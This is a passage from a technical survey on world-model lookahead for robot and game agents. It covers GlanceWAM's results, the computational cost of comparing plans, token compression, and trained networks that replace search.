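*GlanceWAM* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) reduces the delay differently. Its network imagines a single frame about three seconds ahead, keeps it in compressed form, and uses it for roughly four action chunks of 0.8 seconds each. On a real robot, the network prepares the next frame in the background while the robot moves, so choosing a chunk of actions takes only 48 milliseconds.

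GlanceWAM succeeded 72.2% of the time across 24 simulated kitchen tasks, compared with 64.4% for the same video network trained on the same data without the imagined frame. When Wang and colleagues replaced the imagined frame with zeros in a slightly simpler version of GlanceWAM, success fell from 71.5% to 61.6%, even though the network had sometimes trained with parts of the frame missing. The fall below 64.4% suggests that the network had come to depend on the frame, so the separately trained network is a better measure of how much lookahead helps.

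The sharpness of the predicted frame again made little difference. Success was 71.2% with a blurry frame generated in one step and 71.5% with a frame generated in ten. How far ahead the frame lay mattered more. Success rose from 66.3% at 1.4 seconds to 71.6% at three seconds. Over a short interval the scene barely changes, so the prediction adds little to what the robot already sees.

In the main simulated tests, Wang and colleagues paused the simulator while the network imagined the future frame, so those results don't show what happens when the scene changes during that time. In a separate test, refreshing the frame in the background lowered success by only half a point. On the real robot, GlanceWAM ran without pauses and succeeded in 79% of 250 trials, compared with 48% for Fast-WAM. It was weakest at picking up a three-centimeter cube, which is so small in the compressed image that the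 imagined frame can't guide the final grasp precisely.

### What carries over to games

Fast-WAM's result agrees with the Minecraft experiments, where RIG-basic and Dreamer 4's imitation policy also benefited from learning to predict video. The small effect of sharper images is consistent with MuZero, which searches without generating images of the game screen.

The clearest lesson for game research is that researchers should compare lookahead with a forward policy on changed levels as well as on levels like those in training. A network with access to a predicted future and one without it can perform equally well on familiar tasks but very differently on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar levels could miss a real benefit.

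The finding that noise is enough probably doesn't apply to lookahead that compares plans. In Simple-WAM, GlanceWAM and iWAM, the predicted future depends on the current view and the instruction, but not on a proposed action. It shows roughly what a demonstrator would do next, so it is closer to MineDreamer's goal picture than to a rollout. These networks follow a single predicted future, whereas Agima compares two plans.

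In the earlier Sokoban position, such a network would predict how an expert would continue and choose moves to match. To discover the trap, an agent has to predict what follows from one particular push, and it can't get this from an average over plausible futures. JOWA, by contrast, predicts a separate screen for each action it considers.

Some robotics researchers have begun to compare several possible futures. *Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Evaluation* (2026) uses an existing world-action model's imagined futures to choose among several candidates, partly by checking whether each future is consistent with its actions. Kapoor and colleagues propose estimating the value of many possible futures, with one pass for each, and following the best without generating any of them. They have not yet tested the idea.

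## What lookahead costs and how the cost can be cut

The robot networks above follow a single predicted future, and Simple-WAM added only about a fifth to the response time. An agent that compares plans must predict a future for each one. With a large video model this can take minutes per action, while a small latent model can search thousands of plans in under two seconds. A trained network that skips the search takes a few milliseconds, and on several simple control tasks it succeeds more often than the search.

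### The cost of one decision

Suppose an agent compares $N$ plans of $H$ steps each. If predicting one step costs $c$ and scoring a finished plan costs $s$, one decision costs

$$C = N\,(Hc + s)$$

Many planners also work in rounds. They try a batch of random action sequences, keep the best few, and sample new sequences close to those. Planning with $R$ rounds takes $R$ times as much computation as planning with one. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2026) describes the usual planner for LeWorldModel, the small latent model that Bai rebuilt for Super Mario. The planner tries 300 five-step sequences in each of 30 rounds, or 45,000 predictions per plan.

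The formula doesn't include the compute needed to propose the actions. Sampling random sequences takes almost none, but generating proposals with a large language model can take a lot.

The plans don't depend on one another, so a graphics chip can predict the first step of all of them together, then the second step of all of them, and so on. The steps within a plan have to wait their turn, because each prediction is the input to the next. Rounds have to wait too. If the chip has room for all $N$ plans, the delay is roughly

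$$T \approx R\,(H\,t + t_s)$$

where $t$ is the time to predict one step for the whole batch and $t_s$ the time to score it. The number of plans no longer affects the delay, but the chip still does all the arithmetic. A large video model may also fill the chip with a single future, in which case running plans side by side saves little.

Tree search is harder to run in parallel than random sampling, because the choice of which branch to extend depends on the results so far. *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning* (2025) reports this limitation in its planner, which solves large mazes more reliably but can't batch its candidates as easily.

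### Eight plans against a game clock

At 20 actions a second, Minecraft's rate, an agent has 50 milliseconds per decision. Suppose it compares eight plans of five frames each, so it needs 40 imagined frames. Dreamer 4's world model generates about 20 frames a second on one chip, or one every 50 milliseconds. The table shows the delay at that speed and at two higher ones, ignoring the time for scoring:

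| Speed of the world model | Plans one after another | All eight plans in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 20 frames per second | 2,000 ms | 250 ms |
| 100 frames per second | 400 ms | 50 ms |
| 800 frames per second | 50 ms | 6 ms |

The parallel column assumes that a batch of eight frames takes no longer than one frame. Even then, a model that runs at the speed of the game needs 250 milliseconds, and the game advances five frames in that time. The plans covered those same five frames, so the agent finds out which plan was best too late to follow it. At this speed, only a one-frame horizon fits into 50 milliseconds.

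Newer models are faster. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) generates about 83 frames a second on one consumer graphics card, in chunks of four frames that take 48 milliseconds each. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model with 5 billion parameters that produces two frames every 70 milliseconds on a data-center chip, fast enough for a person to play inside it. But these speeds are for generating one future. An agent comparing eight futures has to fit the other seven onto the same chip or use more chips.

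The agent can also plan its next chunk of actions while it carries out the current one. This gives it more time, but it must plan from a predicted frame instead of a real one, which brings back some compounding error. Another option is to vary the amount of planning. *Finding the Time to Think* trains a gate for real-time games that sets how long to search, since more simulations improve the action but delay it.

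Sokoban has no time limit on moves, so slow planning doesn't lower an agent's score. The best agents in Weber and colleagues' tests needed about fifty moves per level, so a delay of two seconds per move adds 100 seconds to a level. The delay still matters to researchers, because testing an agent on 1,000 levels would take about 28 hours on one chip, or three and a half hours if the plans were run in parallel.

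### Measured times

In one of the slowest measured cases, a robot planner using Cosmos, a large video model from Nvidia, took four minutes to choose each action while looking only one step ahead (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025; cited in *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues, 2025). For each decision, the planner tried 80 actions in each of ten rounds. Picking up an object and putting it down takes up to 18 decisions, so one attempt could last more than an hour.

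A latent model in the same tests made ten times as many predictions in 16 seconds. It placed a cup correctly in 80% of trials, while Cosmos never did. The larger search may explain some of that difference.

Two other measurements help to show the range. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Planning in 8 Tokens*, timed a video model that plans routes for a wheeled robot, and Sun, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *INTACT*, timed a search with a small latent model of the LeWorldModel type:

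| World model | Predictions per decision | Time | Average per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos, video | 800 | 4 minutes | 300 ms |
| Navigation model, video | 1,920 | 177 seconds | 92 ms |
| V-JEPA 2, latent | 8,000 | 16 seconds | 2 ms |
| LeWorldModel type, latent | 45,000 | 1.65 seconds | 0.04 ms |

The planner that made the most predictions was the fastest, because the time needed for one prediction varies by a factor of thousands. Although the planners ran on different chips and small models gain more from running in parallel, the size of the prediction is clearly the first thing to reduce.

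Khorrambakht and colleagues reduced the computation that lookahead needs by using a small video model that follows the design of DIAMOND, the Atari world model, and needs only three denoising steps per frame. They trained it on a few hours of a robot playing with objects. A tree search finds a long plan, and a second planner adjusts that plan as new camera images arrive. If the robot strays too far from the plan, the tree search starts again. A network trained on the same play data proposes the actions, which keeps the search close to movements in that data but makes it unlikely to find a good movement that never occurred there.

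*Back on Track* (2026) goes further, with a latent model of only 30 million parameters that corrects a robot's policy when a monitor detects trouble. Planning takes 108 milliseconds, less than the 180 the policy takes. Each decision covers four actions, so the robot can take about 14 actions a second while it plans, which is close to Minecraft's rate but below it.

Prediction takes almost no compute if someone can write the rules of a game as a program. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested this in a small world by comparing lookahead that used a program written by a language model with lookahead that used the language model's own predictions. With the program, the planner looked three steps ahead, took 0.03 seconds per game and scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules. With the language model's predictions, it was limited to two steps, took 86 seconds per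 game and scored 0, partly because it couldn't read some of the model's replies and treated them as "nothing changes". A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5. A program like this suits Sokoban much better than Minecraft, whose rules are harder to recover from images.

### Smaller pictures

Most video models are transformers, which split a frame into tokens and compare each token with the others. Chun, Jeong and Kim (2025), in *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning*, point out that the computation therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens. Halving the tokens can cut the computation by more than half.

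Kim and colleagues' system, CompACT, cuts the tokens per image from 784 to 16 or 8. It builds these tokens from the output of a pretrained image encoder that captures which objects are present and where. A separate decoder can turn the tokens into a picture by filling in plausible textures. The new tokens also take far fewer passes to generate than the old ones, which required repeated denoising.

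The robot's planner compares 80 routes of eight steps, predicts each route three times, and picks the one whose last image looks most like the goal. Path error measures the distance between the planned route and the recorded one, on two sets of recordings called RECON and SCAND:

| Version | Total planning time | Path error, RECON | Path error, SCAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 tokens | 178.8 s | 1.262 | 1.065 |
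| 16 tokens | 5.8 s | 1.330 | 1.358 |
| 8 tokens | 4.8 s | 1.373 | 1.391 |
| 16 tokens, scored without images | 2.2 s | 1.379 | – |

The supplement to *Planning in 8 Tokens* reports a larger speedup, from 177.05 seconds to 1.34, but only for the rollouts. Decoding the final images for scoring slowed from 0.65 seconds to 3.87, so scoring now takes most of the time. Comparing the tokens directly avoids the decoding and cuts the total to about two seconds. The plan covers two seconds of driving, so even this version takes about as long to make a plan as the robot takes to carry it out.

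The loss in accuracy varies by setting, with 16 tokens raising the path error by 5% on RECON and 28% on SCAND. Accuracy also depends on what the tokens contain, since another compression method did worse with 64 tokens than CompACT did with 16. In a game, compression could drop a small detail that decides the outcome, such as the ball in Breakout.

Chun and colleagues keep the original tokens, each of which covers one patch of the image, but predict only a random selection of them. During training, their model learns to work with arbitrary subsets. When the agent plans again, it draws a new selection, so an object that it missed once will probably appear the next time. These are the results for different shares of dropped patches:

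| Patches dropped | Success, average of six tasks | Success, PushT | Time per planning round, PushT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 75.0% | 173 s |
| 50% | 69.7% | 70.0% | 82 s |
| 70% | 53.3% | 28.3% | 59 s |
| 90% | 46.7% | 20.0% | 38 s |

Dropping half the patches halves the time in PushT with little or no loss of success, since the five-point fall is only three episodes out of 60. Performance drops quickly when more than half are dropped. Chun and colleagues also tried choosing the most important patches instead of random ones, but this did no better overall. A patch that looks unimportant at the start of a plan can matter later, once the block has moved into it.

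### Less searching

Planners often use more plans and rounds than they need. Li and colleagues found that some need only a small fraction of their usual search. They set the amount by running the full and reduced searches on the same practice episodes and comparing the outcomes. In one PushT test, searches of 2,400 and 9,000 sequences both had 96% success, although they chose different actions.

The planners in that study encoded the current image and the goal again in every round, though neither had changed. Storing the results made planning up to 2.45 times as fast without changing the agent's choices.

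Extra planning rounds can even make an agent succeed less often. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) replayed 16 PushT situations and varied only the number of rounds the planner spent improving its plan at one decision. The agent succeeded in 9 situations with 4 rounds, 8 situations with 8 rounds, and 7 situations with 12 rounds. In both situations where the outcome changed, the longer search found a plan with a better predicted score, but that plan failed. Both situations came from one scene, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

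Some models save time by predicting each future state without waiting for the previous one. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) predicts the state after one action, after two actions and so on, directly from the real starting state. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) also produces all the future states in one pass. Both follow an idea that Asadi and colleagues proposed in 2019. However, these models must learn the combined effect of many actions, which is harder than learning the effect of one. In Li and colleagues' tests, Fast LeWorldModel did about as well as the original LeWorldModel.

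### Training a network to replace the search

A larger saving comes from not searching at all. Nguyen and colleagues left LeWorldModel unchanged and trained a small network on the recordings it had learned from. The network receives the current latent state, the latent state of the goal and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. Training takes about 20 minutes on one chip, and each decision then costs 100 to 130 times less than with the search. These are the success rates over 200 episodes per task:

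| Task | Search | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 84.0% | 100% |
| PushT | 82.5% | 84.2% |
| Cube (moving a block with a robot arm) | 67.0% | 98.7% |
| Reacher (a two-jointed arm) | 70.3% | 99.7% |

The network receives a new image after every action, while the search chooses 25 actions at a time and receives a new image only after carrying them all out. Some of the network's lead may come from these more frequent observations.

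Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Their network, INTACT, learned together with its world model, and in the main tests it also committed to 25 actions at a time. These are averages over the same four tasks:

| Method | Candidates | Time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search from random sequences | 9,000 | 1,650 ms | 80.9% |
| Search starting from the network's plan | 9,000 | 1,480 ms | 94.6% |
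| Network alone | 0 | 4–5 ms | 95.6% |
| Network plus a small search near its plan | 384 | 203 ms | 96.6% |

A full search starting from the network's plan did no better than the plan itself. A small search close to the plan raised success by one point, but slightly lowered it in a version that shared one encoder across all four tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues' network is a forward policy by the definition used here, since it never predicts an outcome. INTACT is also a forward policy for the first five actions of each plan, but it uses predicted states to choose the rest. In these results, forward policies therefore beat lookahead with similar or identical world models. But the policies learned from recordings of the tasks they were tested on, and they have the weaknesses of imitation. Sun and colleagues trained only on successful expert runs, so the network may not recover after a large mistake.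 It can also average incompatible actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

Nguyen and colleagues' network also did worse when the goal was farther away, solving 94% of PushT episodes at five steps and 70% at fifty. With a larger budget, search reached 90% on the standard PushT test, above the network's 84%, but used 35 times as much computation. None of the four tasks is built around moves that can't be undone, as in the Sokoban trap, and Nguyen and colleagues list irreversible situations among those they still want to test.

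The search can be difficult to replace on harder control problems. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) examined TD-MPC2, which has both a planner and a policy. The policy performed about as well as the planner at making a simulated walker run, but much worse than the planner at controlling a humanoid and a dog, whose bodies have many more joints.

Other methods compromise by keeping some prediction. *LeFlow* (2026) trains a network to generate a path through latent space, then checks the path with a rollout. *LePlanner* (2026) trains a network to improve a plan in a few steps using the world model's predictions. In Chen's tests, LePlanner solved all 16 PushT scenes with a total planning time of less than six seconds. A standard method that adjusts the actions step by step solved seven and took 218 seconds. Chen couldn't rule out that those scenes were in LePlanner's training data.

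### Would the computation do more in training?

All these replacements use extra computation once, in training, to reduce the computation needed for every decision. The best-known measurement of this trade-off is in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero to play Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. On a 9-by-9 board, the paper varied the search from one to 512 positions per move. Ten times as much training computation could replace about 15 times as much search with no loss of strength, down to the minimum of one position per move.

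Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the agent will play. Let $T$ be the original cost of training and $s$ the cost of searching one move. Ten times the training costs an extra $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}s$ on every move, so it pays for itself after

$$n = \frac{9T}{\tfrac{14}{15}\,s} \approx 9.6\,\frac{T}{s}$$

moves. If the original training cost as much as searching a million moves, the agent would have to play almost ten million before the extra training saved computation overall. For a research agent that plays a few thousand test games, search is the cheaper way to gain strength. For a product with millions of players it probably isn't, and where a clock limits each move, training may be the only option.

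Jones's agents searched with the exact rules of Hex, so their predictions contained no errors. With a learned world model, the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training could be quite different. More search eventually stops helping, as Hamrick and colleagues found with MuZero, while extra training can improve both the world model and the policy.

There is little direct evidence on this. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that few studies of this kind exist and lists Jones's among them. It finds that the best model size grows predictably with training computation. This finding helps in planning a large forward policy, but the study doesn't compare such a policy with lookahead.

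Experiments in games give mixed evidence on lookahead. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues' recurrent network DRC beat I2A without any rollouts, which suggests that a better forward policy helped more there than imagination did. In household tasks described in text, Imagine-then-Plan beat agents with a similar budget but no world model, though reinforcement learning may explain part of its lead. This comparison is still missing for agents that draw their predictions as images, such as RIG and Agima.
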